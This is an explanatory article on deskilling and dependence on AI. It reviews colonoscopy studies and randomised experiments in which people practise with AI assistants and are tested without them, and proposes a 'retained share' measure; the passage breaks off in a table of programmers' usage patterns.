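# Deskilling and dependence on AI: how much capability people keep

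## How to tell whether people have kept a capability

People who work with an AI system often produce more or better work than they could alone. Researchers who study deskilling and dependence ask whether these people could still do the work without the system, and whether they would notice if it went wrong. Engineers and psychologists were asking the same questions about control rooms and cockpits decades before chatbots existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

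A hypothetical claims handler at an insurance company reads files and decides what each policy covers, and her supervisor marks a sample of her decisions out of 100. She scores 60 on her own and 80 with an AI assistant that reads the file first and proposes a decision. The company clearly gets better decisions, but it is harder to say how much of the improvement is hers, and that depends on what happens to the assistant.

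The assistant may disappear, either for an afternoon because of an outage or for good because the company lets the contract lapse. This is *withdrawal*, and it leaves her with whatever she can do alone. In a *freeze*, the developer stops producing more capable versions but the present one keeps running. Her 80 is then fairly safe as long as the insurance policies stay roughly as they are, but any further gain has to come from people using the same tool better. Anyone estimating the effect of a halt in AI progress has to guess how large that gain would be. The assistant may also be wrong, say about a clause that the company changed last month, and she may sign off its decision without noticing. She still has the tool in that case, but she needs enough understanding to object to it.

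### The terms

*Assisted performance* is how well a person does a task when the AI or other automated system is available, and *unaided performance* is how well the same person does it without the system. For example, a cook's assisted performance is how well they cook with recipes on a phone, and their unaided performance is how well they cook from memory.

*Deskilling* is a decline in unaided performance, caused by relying on a system, in someone who already had the skill. A taxi driver who once knew the city but cannot cross it without directions after five years of using satellite navigation has been deskilled. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes this as atrophy, in which each act of delegation may be reasonable, even efficient, but together they erode the skill. Endoscopists who found fewer polyps unaided after AI arrived in their clinics may be an example,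 though researchers dispute the cause. The word also has an older meaning, the disappearance of whole skilled roles, which *The AI Deskilling Paradox* in Communications of the ACM traces to factory automation in the late nineteenth century. A job can lose its skilled content in that way without any worker getting worse at anything, so here the word refers only to a person's loss of skill.

*Never-skilling* is a novice's failure to learn a skill because a system did the work that would have taught it. A new taxi driver who has followed the navigation screen since the first day, for example, may never learn the streets. According to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*, medical researchers used the term in *Nature Medicine* for trainees who rely on AI in their formative clinical years, but acknowledged that there is no direct evidence from medical training.

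*Dependence* means being unable to get an acceptable result without the system, whether the person lost the skill or never had it. A *reserve* is the unaided skill that an organisation keeps for when its usual system is unavailable. For example, a taxi firm might keep a few drivers who still know the streets.

*Verification* is finding out whether a piece of work is correct and fit for use. For example, a diner verifies a restaurant bill by adding it up and checking that it is for the right table. *Automation bias* is accepting a system's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Researchers call the first a commission error, such as when a driver follows a navigation system's route into a closed road. They call the second an omission error, such as when a writer sends a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the spellchecker did not underline it.

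### The retained share

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out that a person may do better with an AI assistant today while learning less from the work, and that a single measurement taken with the assistant on cannot detect this. Finding out what the person has learned requires testing them again with the assistant off.

Call her unaided score before she used the assistant U0, her assisted score A, and her unaided score afterwards U1. The *retained share* is the part of the gain that remains without the system:

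retained share = (U1 − U0) / (A − U0)

This calculation is the reference's own, not an established measure, and the scores are invented. Suppose the handler scores 60 before she starts using the assistant (U0) and 80 with it (A), a gain of 20 points. If she later scores 65 with the assistant off, she has kept 5 of those 20 points, a share of 0.25. If she scores 60, the share is 0. If she scores 50, she has lost 10 points from her starting score, half as many as the assistant added, and the share is −0.5.

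Often nobody measured U0. A control group (comparable people who did the same work over the same period without the system) can then stand in for it. But this changes the question somewhat. Suppose that handlers without an assistant went from 60 to 68 over the year, simply by doing the job:

| Her unaided score afterwards | Share, against her own earlier 60 | Share, against a control group at 68 |
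|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 60 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 50 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

A handler who scores 65 has improved, but less than she would have without AI. Studies of novices therefore need a control group. A novice who scores badly at both the start and the end shows no decline, so only a comparison with learners who didn't use AI can show that something went wrong.

The control group has to be comparable to the AI group. In a fractions experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) dropped participants who solved fewer than 3 of 12 practice problems. Participants with an AI model in the sidebar could pass by copying its answers, so weak participants may have stayed in the AI group but been dropped from the control group. In their next experiment, the researchers gave everyone a short pretest without help and filtered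 on that.

The ratio means little when A is close to U0. If the assistant raises the handler's score only from 60 to 62, an ordinary bad day that puts her at 58 gives a share of −1. If the assistant makes her worse, the sign flips. With U0 still at 60, A = 55 and U1 = 50 give a share of 2, which looks like a large gain even though her score fell. In such cases it is better to report the differences in points. The ratio also doesn't show whether a score is good enough. A handler with a share of 0 is not dependent if the company accepts any score above 55, but a handler with a share of 0.25 is dependent if the company needs 70.

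*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes other measures. One uses periodic "AI-off" tests to measure the change in unaided performance per unit of time, so a fall from 60 to 50 over ten months is a drift of −1 point a month. This has the same numerator as the retained share but ignores how much the assistant contributed. Another measure divides the AI's score when working alone by the score of person and AI together. If the assistant alone would reach 78, the handler's ratio is 78/80, or 0.975, which falls in the range the paper labels AI-dominated. This ratio measures what each contributes while the system is on, and a handler with this ratio could have any retained share. Di Santi and Florida tested their measures in a computer simulation, not on people.

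### Why an unaided score may be poor

If the handler does score 50, she may have lost the skill, but at least three other things could produce the same score.

If a person has really lost a skill, she should still score low on new cases when she has all the information she needs, enough time, a reason to try and no advice in front of her. Her score should improve with practice, but not much with anything else.

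A low score may mean that a person has stopped trying rather than lost the skill. The natural test is to pay people for correct answers, because if their scores jump, lack of skill wasn't the cause. Liu and colleagues looked for reduced effort by giving people a "skip" button. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so they interpreted a skip as a decision not to engage, independent of ability. Ability may still affect skipping, since people who doubt that they can solve a problem have more reason to skip it, but counting skips separately from errors is far more informative than a single score.

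People can defer to an AI tool while its advice is on the screen, even in a test meant to measure their own judgement. Testers can detect this by giving them similar cases, some with wrong advice and some with none. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* made a comparison of this kind. When the warning software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7 percent more prescribing errors than in a control condition with no software. Evidently, they could find some errors on their own that they missed when a program was supposed to catch them.

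Experts also defer to AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Lost skill cannot explain the drop, because radiologists do not forget how to read mammograms over the course of 50 images.

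To find out what people who defer to AI can do on their own, a tester has to take the advice away, because paying them for correct answers does not reliably stop them from deferring. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning problems and a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong. Compared with people working alone, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. Paying people for each correct answer and giving them immediate feedback did not eliminate the pattern.

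Finally, the handler may not know the current state of the case. If the assistant has been corresponding with a claimant for three weeks and then fails, she takes over a case she has not followed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) calls running knowledge of this kind "working storage" and observes that operators who controlled industrial plants by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build it up. A tester can likewise give the handler half an hour with the file. If her score then recovers, she had kept the skill.

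For an organisation that depends on people catching errors, Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in otherwise verified work, then having staff look for them with and without the automated checker. The testers should also count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London. Her five-page paper draws on other people's studies of process plants and flight decks rather than an experiment of its own. She argues that designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as possible and leave operators the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill: an experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Manual skills deteriorate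 without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a beginner again. Operators also have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

Knowledge fades in much the same way. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how an industrial plant works by operating it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practical exercises does not replace that experience. Before the term "never-skilling" existed, Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

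Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. The company also installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly.

She recommends practice through a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or else time on a simulator. (At one plant she knew of, the operators switched the process to manual on night shifts unless managers were present.) The most successful systems rarely need human intervention, so they may require the greatest investment in training.

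The paper gives no figure for how fast skill fades or how much practice would preserve it. Its argument also applies more to some jobs than to others. Someone or something has to keep an aircraft stable in flight, but an insurer can usually leave a file until tomorrow. Bainbridge says that where shutting down is simple and cheap, the straightforward solution is to do it automatically.

### Skills worth giving up

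It can be sensible to let a skill go if the tool is reliable and the skill has no other use, because practice takes time away from other work. Few people regret being unable to calculate a square root by hand. Gan and Gan's model shows how a firm might rationally let its checking skills decline. They accept that the human reserve of those skills can be small or zero when another check remains good enough, or when the firm can safely delay the decision or suspend the service.

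Calculators are the usual example. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies which found that calculator use improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. This is good evidence that a tool need not erode skill, but weaker evidence that losing a skill does no harm, because schools kept teaching arithmetic. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that schools adapted to preserve core competencies while shifting the emphasis towards higher-order reasoning.

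The loss of navigation skill is more worrying. Margondai and colleagues also cite a finding that habitual GPS use predicts worse spatial memory and a steeper decline in it over three years. Commuters with charged phones may not care whether they can find their way unaided, but they may still need spatial memory for other things.

Generative AI may differ from earlier tools. Margondai and colleagues argue that those tools took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts, while generative systems take over the composing as well. They call this a hypothesis with early and methodologically limited support, which seems right.

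People also need some skills to check a tool's work, even if the tool is usually reliable. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist interviewed by Communications of the ACM, counts the ability to verify a calculation among the skills that society should treat as "non-negotiable". Checking a calculator takes little skill. Anyone who knows that 19 times 21 is about 400 will distrust an answer of 3,990. The claims handler needs much more skill to check the assistant. To see that it has misread an exclusion clause, she has to be able to read one herself, which is most of the skill she would be giving up.

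## Doctors looking for polyps with and without AI

Most of the clinical evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy. In this examination, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the patient's large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly pulling the tube back out. The doctor is mainly looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer and can usually be removed during the same examination. An endoscopist's *adenoma detection rate* is the percentage of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention, so hospitals use the rate to measure quality.

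Computer-aided detection is AI software that analyses the camera image in real time and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor still steers the camera and decides whether anything in the box is worth removing.

### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well experienced doctors find polyps without AI after getting used to working with it. Four Polish clinics installed an AI system in November and December 2021 for a trial in which the processor switched on and off automatically by date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before installation with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after installation, while the doctors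 were learning the system. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

Before the AI arrived, doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), where a value below 1 means that doctors had become less likely to find an adenoma. The rate fell at all four clinics.

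Oddly, on the days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 186 of those 734 examinations (25.3 percent), a lower rate than they had achieved on their own in the autumn, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. With these three rates, the formula for the retained share gives about 2, which is meaningless because assisted performance was below the starting point. Perhaps the doctors had lost so much ability or attention that the AI made up for only half of the loss. Or perhaps the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered detection with and without AI even if no doctor had lost any skill.

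### What else changed that winter

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes between the two periods. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from the waiting list for diagnostic examinations. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors with busier schedules may have been more tired or had less time. He also asks whether someone with 27 years of experience could really lose a skill in three months, or whether the doctors had only changed their habits.

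The study had no control group of clinics without AI, so it could only adjust for what the clinics had recorded. The median age of patients fell from 62 to 59, which should lower detection, and the proportion of men rose from 38 to 45 percent, which should raise it. Adjusting for both barely changed the odds ratio. But the records gave no reason for the examination in 35 percent of cases before and 40 percent after, so it was hard to tell whether the mix of patients had changed in other ways. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critique for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) expects that some confounding remains.

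Zhou also objects that the study has no withdrawal times, meaning how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while removing the scope. A hurried inspection may miss adenomas. If withdrawals had become shorter, the heavier workload would be a plausible explanation for the fall in detection, whereas unchanged times would make lost skill or attention more plausible.

Another published objection is that the study's secondary outcomes did not clearly decline, which Margondai and colleagues find hard to reconcile with real skill loss. I think this objection is weaker than it sounds.

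The number of adenomas per examination fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, much the same proportional drop as in the detection rate. The drop was not statistically significant because the count varies so much from patient to patient. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, held steady (0.062 and 0.063 per examination), but there were fewer than 50 in each period, too few to rule out a moderate fall.

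The fall also varied widely between doctors and clinics. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4, a change that chance could easily explain. The rate fell by 12.1 points at the clinic that started highest, at 39.7 percent, and by roughly 1 and 4 points at the two that started lowest. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, which means that a clinic with an unusually good autumn will probably do worse in the winter even if nothing else changes. This may explain why rates fell furthest at the best clinics, but not why the average fell, since clinics with an unusually bad autumn should have improved.

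The researchers' explanation is that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when it is off. That describes reduced effort at least as much as lost skill. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes moved less over colonoscopy images when the software was on. The experiment shows that people search differently with AI, but not that the change persists without it.

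van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, accept the fall but interpret it as "skill reallocation". On their account, doctors who can count on the software to spot polyps may spend less attention on spotting and more on exposing the whole lining or deciding what to do about a lesion. This would be unsafe only if hospitals failed to preserve the skills they need when the AI is absent or wrong. The study did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else.

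In a reply printed with the letter from van de Sande and colleagues, three of the study's authors call their work "hypothesis-generating" and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the fall. They say the field needs better trials to determine whether the effect is real.

### A Norwegian trial that took the AI away

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. Seven were inexperienced, with between 100 and 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and the other six had done more than 1,000.

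The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Norway's quality registry uses this measure instead of the adenoma detection rate because no laboratory has to examine the tissue.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% (216/678) | 39.5% (257/651) | 36.3% (173/476) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
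| Experienced | 28.3% (304/1,075) | 26.7% (291/1,088) | 27.2% (284/1,045) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

The inexperienced doctors' detection rate rose 7.6 points with AI and was still 4.4 points above its starting level after the AI was removed, a retained share of 0.58. This is weak evidence that they learned something lasting from the software, because the remaining gain came largely from the weaker detectors doing a smaller share of the examinations. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates did 299 of the group's 678 examinations in the first phase and only 56 of its 476 in the last. The odds ratio, which adjusts for which doctor did each examination, was 1.03, meaning almost no improvement. If every doctor had kept the same share of the work as in the first phase, the final rate would have been about 30 percent, slightly below where the group began.

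On the odds-ratio scale, the retained share falls to about 0.09. This estimate is very uncertain. Even if the gain from AI is treated as exact, the interval around 1.03 allows shares from about −0.75 to 0.93. The comparison also doesn't adjust for changes in the patients. Those in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, so they probably had more polyps to find, which could hide a small decline in skill.

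One might also expect inexperienced doctors to improve with practice. On average, they were 17 months further into the study in the last phase than in the first, so a flat result could mean that AI kept them from improving. A group of similar doctors who never used AI would have settled this, but the trial had none. But Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies, so a flat result may be normal.

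The experienced doctors found slightly fewer polyps with AI than before it, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked the software and made little use of it, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. Experienced doctors elsewhere have had similar results. Uri Ladabaum's group at Stanford, in *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance* (2023), tested the same brand of software for three months in ordinary practice. According to Zhou, who works there, doctors found adenomas in 40.1 percent of examinations with the software and 41.8 percent without, and the unit did not keep the software. Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues later surveyed and interviewed the doctors for *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, because several trials in ordinary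 practice had failed to reproduce the gains from randomised trials.

### Whether the studies conflict

The Polish study found a fall among experienced doctors and the Norwegian trial did not, but a true odds ratio of about 0.8 would be compatible with both results. The interval runs from 0.53 to 0.89 for the Polish doctors and from 0.76 to 1.12 for the experienced Norwegians. Overlapping intervals do not prove that the results agree, so it helps to compare the odds ratios directly. Dividing the Polish odds ratio by the Norwegian one gives 0.74, with an interval of roughly 0.54 to 1.03. That interval only just includes 1, which would mean no difference, so chance could account for the gap.

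The studies also measured different things. The Polish rate includes adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian one excludes polyps under 5 millimetres. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which AI raised the share of patients found to have adenomas of 5 millimetres or less from 26.5 to 33.7 percent. If doctors who rely on AI stop looking carefully for tiny adenomas, the effect would show up in the Polish rate but not the Norwegian one.

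The Polish doctors kept switching between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. A habit of waiting for the box to appear could well fade this way. But the experienced Norwegians are a poor test of the idea, because they had gained nothing measurable from the software and may never have relied on it enough to form the habit.

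A Japanese study by Taishi Okumura and colleagues is a better test, because doctors performed some examinations with AI and others without it throughout the study. It covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In examinations without AI, doctors who began with a detection rate of at least 25 percent kept improving, and those who began lower showed no significant change. Continued exposure to AI evidently does not always reduce unaided detection. However, ordinary learning over three years could have offset any loss. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the findings, also notes that the study took place at a single hospital and that the research team included developers of the software.

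*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, points out that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the examinations without AI. The letter suggests that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, a doctor's detection rate could stay steady while the examination became less useful to the patient.

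Current evidence makes it plausible that experienced doctors who use AI only on some days detect somewhat fewer polyps when they work without it, though the drop may be temporary. Nobody has shown that they lose the ability to recognise an adenoma.

### Trainees who learned with AI

The worry for trainees is never-skilling, which means never learning to find polyps without AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite when it compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 examinations each after training, all done without AI, the doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 percent of examinations, against 30.3 percent for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss (12.5 against 7.1 percent).

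The researchers think that frequent alerts during training taught the doctors to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. The AI-trained group did take longer to withdraw the scope, typically 9 minutes compared with 8 for the other group, although times were missing for 38 percent of examinations. Trainees could plausibly learn this way, because they see the box, look again and learn what a subtle polyp looks like, while still doing all the steering and inspecting.

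But 6,000 examinations by only six doctors are much less informative than the number suggests. The study used existing records and did not assign trainees to groups at random, so one group may have contained better doctors. The six experienced Norwegians ranged from 11.6 to 37.3 percent before they had used any AI in the trial, so a gap of 5 points between two groups of three could easily be due to chance. The study is a reason to doubt that AI always prevents trainees from learning, but it cannot show that AI makes them better.

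### When the gain outweighs the loss

Suppose that the Polish fall is real and entirely due to AI. A hospital could still come out ahead if it used AI in enough of its examinations. Let AI add *g* points to the detection rate, compared with the rate before the hospital had it, and let *s* be the share of examinations that doctors do without it, each at a loss of 6 points. The net effect on the hospital's detection rate is

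net effect = (1 − s)g − 6s

which is zero when s = g / (g + 6).

A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found a gain of 8.1 points with AI. With g = 8, the hospital breaks even when its doctors work without AI in 8/14, or 57 percent, of examinations. It gains as long as they have AI in at least 43 percent.

The trials may overstate g. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if the doctors in those trials also used AI for other patients, their unaided detection may already have fallen, which would make AI look better by comparison. If it had fallen by the full 6 points, AI would add only 2 points to what doctors could do before they had it, so g would be 2 and the break-even share would be 2/8, or 25 percent. Zhou replies that Budzyń's argument is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's control group had used AI.

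| Share of examinations without AI | Net effect if g = 8 | Net effect if g = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +7.7 | +1.8 |
| 25% | +4.5 | 0 |
| 47% | +1.4 | −1.8 |
| 57% | 0 | −2.6 |
| 75% | −2.5 | −4.0 |

The Polish clinics did 47 percent of their examinations without AI in the second period, so whether they gained or lost overall depends on which value of g is right. Their own figures give a worse result than either column. Detection with AI was 3.1 points below the old unaided rate, which makes g negative, so no amount of AI use would make up for the loss in unaided detection. A hospital like Stanford's, where AI added nothing, would also have a net loss if its doctors' unaided detection fell. If the Norwegian result is right and there is no lasting loss, any positive g is a net gain.

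The 6-point loss is uncertain. With g = 8, the break-even share ranges from 43 to 83 percent across the Polish study's confidence interval. The loss might also grow as s shrinks, because doctors who almost never work unaided get little practice. The points are also not equally valuable, since many of the extra adenomas found with AI are tiny, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of the field, notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces bowel cancer.

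van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule practice with the AI off, either in routine work or in simulation, much as some industries require of their operators. Nobody has established that this works. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote both the Polish and the Norwegian papers, says in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* that there is no established solution to deskilling. Practice on real patients also has a price. In a hospital that lacks AI only during outages, say for 2 percent of examinations, a loss of 6 points on those lowers the overall rate by 0.12 points. Switching the AI off for another 5 percent as practice would give up 0.4 points if g is 8, more than three times what it could recover.

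That sum is correct only if g stays constant while doctors' skills decline. But the software can only mark what the camera sees, so a doctor who inspects the bowel less thoroughly will miss adenomas with the AI on too. Practice without the AI might therefore help doctors find enough extra adenomas in the other 93 percent of examinations to make up for those missed during practice.

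## Experiments in which people practise with AI and are tested without it

The comparison of endoscopists trained with and without AI covered only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to their training. Researchers who study pupils or online volunteers can recruit hundreds of people and randomly assign some of them to use AI. Usually, one group practises a task with an AI assistant and a control group practises it without one. Everyone then takes the same test without the assistant. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so if their test scores differ by more than chance would explain, practising with AI caused the difference.

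If the AI group scores lower on the test, they may have learned less because the assistant solved problems they would otherwise have worked out themselves, which is never-skilling on a small scale. They may also have put less effort into the test. Most of these experiments are too short for people to lose a skill they had held for years.

### Good practice scores, poor test scores

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind in mathematics, with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it took place over four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Some pupils practised with a GPT-4 chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, others used a tutoring version, and a control group had no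 AI.

The tutor ran on the same model as the plain chatbot but had extra instructions meant to protect learning. It gave hints without directly giving away the answer, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot earned grades 48 percent higher than the control group's, and those with the tutor earned grades 127 percent higher. In the exam without AI, the tutor group scored about the same as the control group, and the plain-chatbot group scored 17 percent lower.

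These percentages are relative to the control group's grades, so they do not give an exact retained share. If the control group's average grade was the same in practice and in the exam, the share was about −0.35 for the plain chatbot and 0 for the tutor. The tutor's pupils did more than twice as well as the control group in practice but learned no more from it. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have overestimated how much both AI groups had learned. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the pupils who used AI, including the high achievers, were also too optimistic about their learning.

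Liu and colleagues found lower scores among adults too, in three online experiments with 1,222 participants. Their assistant, which ran on GPT-5, already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers removed the assistant without warning before the last three problems.

In the first experiment, on fractions, the AI group solved 57 percent of the test problems and the control group solved 74 percent. This gap is hard to trust because the researchers dropped 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. If those 43 people would have solved about 10 percent of the problems, including them would lower the control group's score to 57 percent and close the gap. The exclusions probably distorted the result less than that, because some of those people may only have failed an attention check.

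The second experiment had a pretest and excluded similar proportions of both groups. The control group also had a sidebar showing pretest solutions they had already seen, so that both groups lost something from the screen before the test. The AI group scored 71 percent on the test and the control group 77 percent. This 6-point gap is about a third of the first estimate and much more credible.

The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college-admission test. After five practice questions, the AI group answered 76 percent of the test questions correctly, compared with 89 percent for the control group. Only 168 people remained in the analysis, so the 13-point gap is a less precise estimate than the one for fractions, but it is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007).

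Programmers are perhaps a closer match to people who use AI at work. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and then a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz about Trio without AI.

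The AI group scored about 50 percent on the quiz and the control group about 67 percent. The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, though everyone in it finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time. The participants were new to Trio, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years.

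Shen and Tamkin had difficulty keeping AI out of their control group. In the first pilot, 35 percent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 percent still did in the second pilot, after stricter warnings. The researchers then changed recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Online experiments without such checks may underestimate the effect of AI, because some of the control group may also be using it.

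### Less learning or less effort

Liu and colleagues paid a flat fee regardless of score, so participants had little reason to persist once the assistant was removed. In the reading experiment, the AI group skipped 8 percent of the test questions and the control group skipped 1 percent. In the first fractions experiment, the AI group skipped 20 percent and the control group 11 percent. In the second, the figures were 10 and 7 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

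Skipping explains only part of the AI group's lower scores. The AI group correctly answered about 83 percent of the reading questions they attempted, and the control group about 90 percent, so skipping accounts for roughly half of the gap in reading scores. In the second fractions experiment, it accounts for about a third. These shares may be too high, because some people who skipped a question would have got it wrong.

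Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons people might give up sooner. After an AI has answered questions in seconds, working one out alone may feel slower and harder than it used to. People who have not worked alone may also have a poor idea of what they can do. The experiments did not test either explanation.

By contrast, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, paid 124 participants for correct answers to puzzles, each of which involved putting six objects in order using five clues. Everyone worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. The "AI" was a simulation that revealed the correct position of one object each time a participant asked. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another. In the last phase each point was worth 18 cents.

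In that phase all three groups were about equally accurate, but people who had previously had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none. The group with more expensive help took 87 seconds, so having an assistant available did not by itself slow people down. Missed practice seems a more natural explanation than lack of effort, since everyone was earning money for correct solutions. Some objects carried markings that hinted at their positions, and participants could learn these cues only by working on the puzzles.

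These results are fairly weak. Wu and colleagues also measured speed and accuracy together as correct placements per minute. From the first phase to the last, this rate rose by 1.95 for people without AI and by 1.32 for people with cheap help, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level, even in a one-sided test.

Shen and Tamkin's quiz also gives some evidence of missed learning. The gap between the AI group and the control group was largest on debugging, which means finding out why code fails, and smallest on reading code. The control group had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, so they had practised debugging more. If the AI group had simply been trying less, one might expect a similar gap on every kind of question. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison in advance, and the quiz had only a few questions of each type.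 The result is still worrying because debugging is one of the skills people need to maintain code that an AI has written.

### People who asked for answers and people who asked for explanations

Not everyone with an assistant uses it in the same way. At the end of their second fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group what they had mainly used it for:

| Main use of the assistant | People | Test score | Change from pretest (points) | Skipped |
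|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 189 | 65% | −11 | 13% |
| Hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% | +5 | 5% |
| No use | 37 | 89% | +11 | 7% |
| Control group, no AI | 277 | 77% | +1 | 7% |

People chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed from the start, and their scores do not establish that asking for answers harms learning while asking for hints does not. The 37 people who ignored the assistant, for example, practised without AI, as the control group did, yet scored 12 points higher. AI they did not use can hardly have caused that, so they were probably better at fractions or more determined.

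The pretest did not reveal this difference. The four groups had similar scores, but the test had only three easy one-step problems, which could not separate good students from very good ones. People who asked for hints may also have been more interested in fractions than people who asked for answers.

Random assignment makes it possible to estimate the average loss among people who used the assistant. If the 37 people who ignored it lost nothing by having it, the other 271 account for the whole gap and lost about 7 points on average, compared with 6 across the full group. The data cannot show how that loss was divided between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints.

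Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of their developers and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns:

| Pattern | What the developers did | People | Quiz score | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
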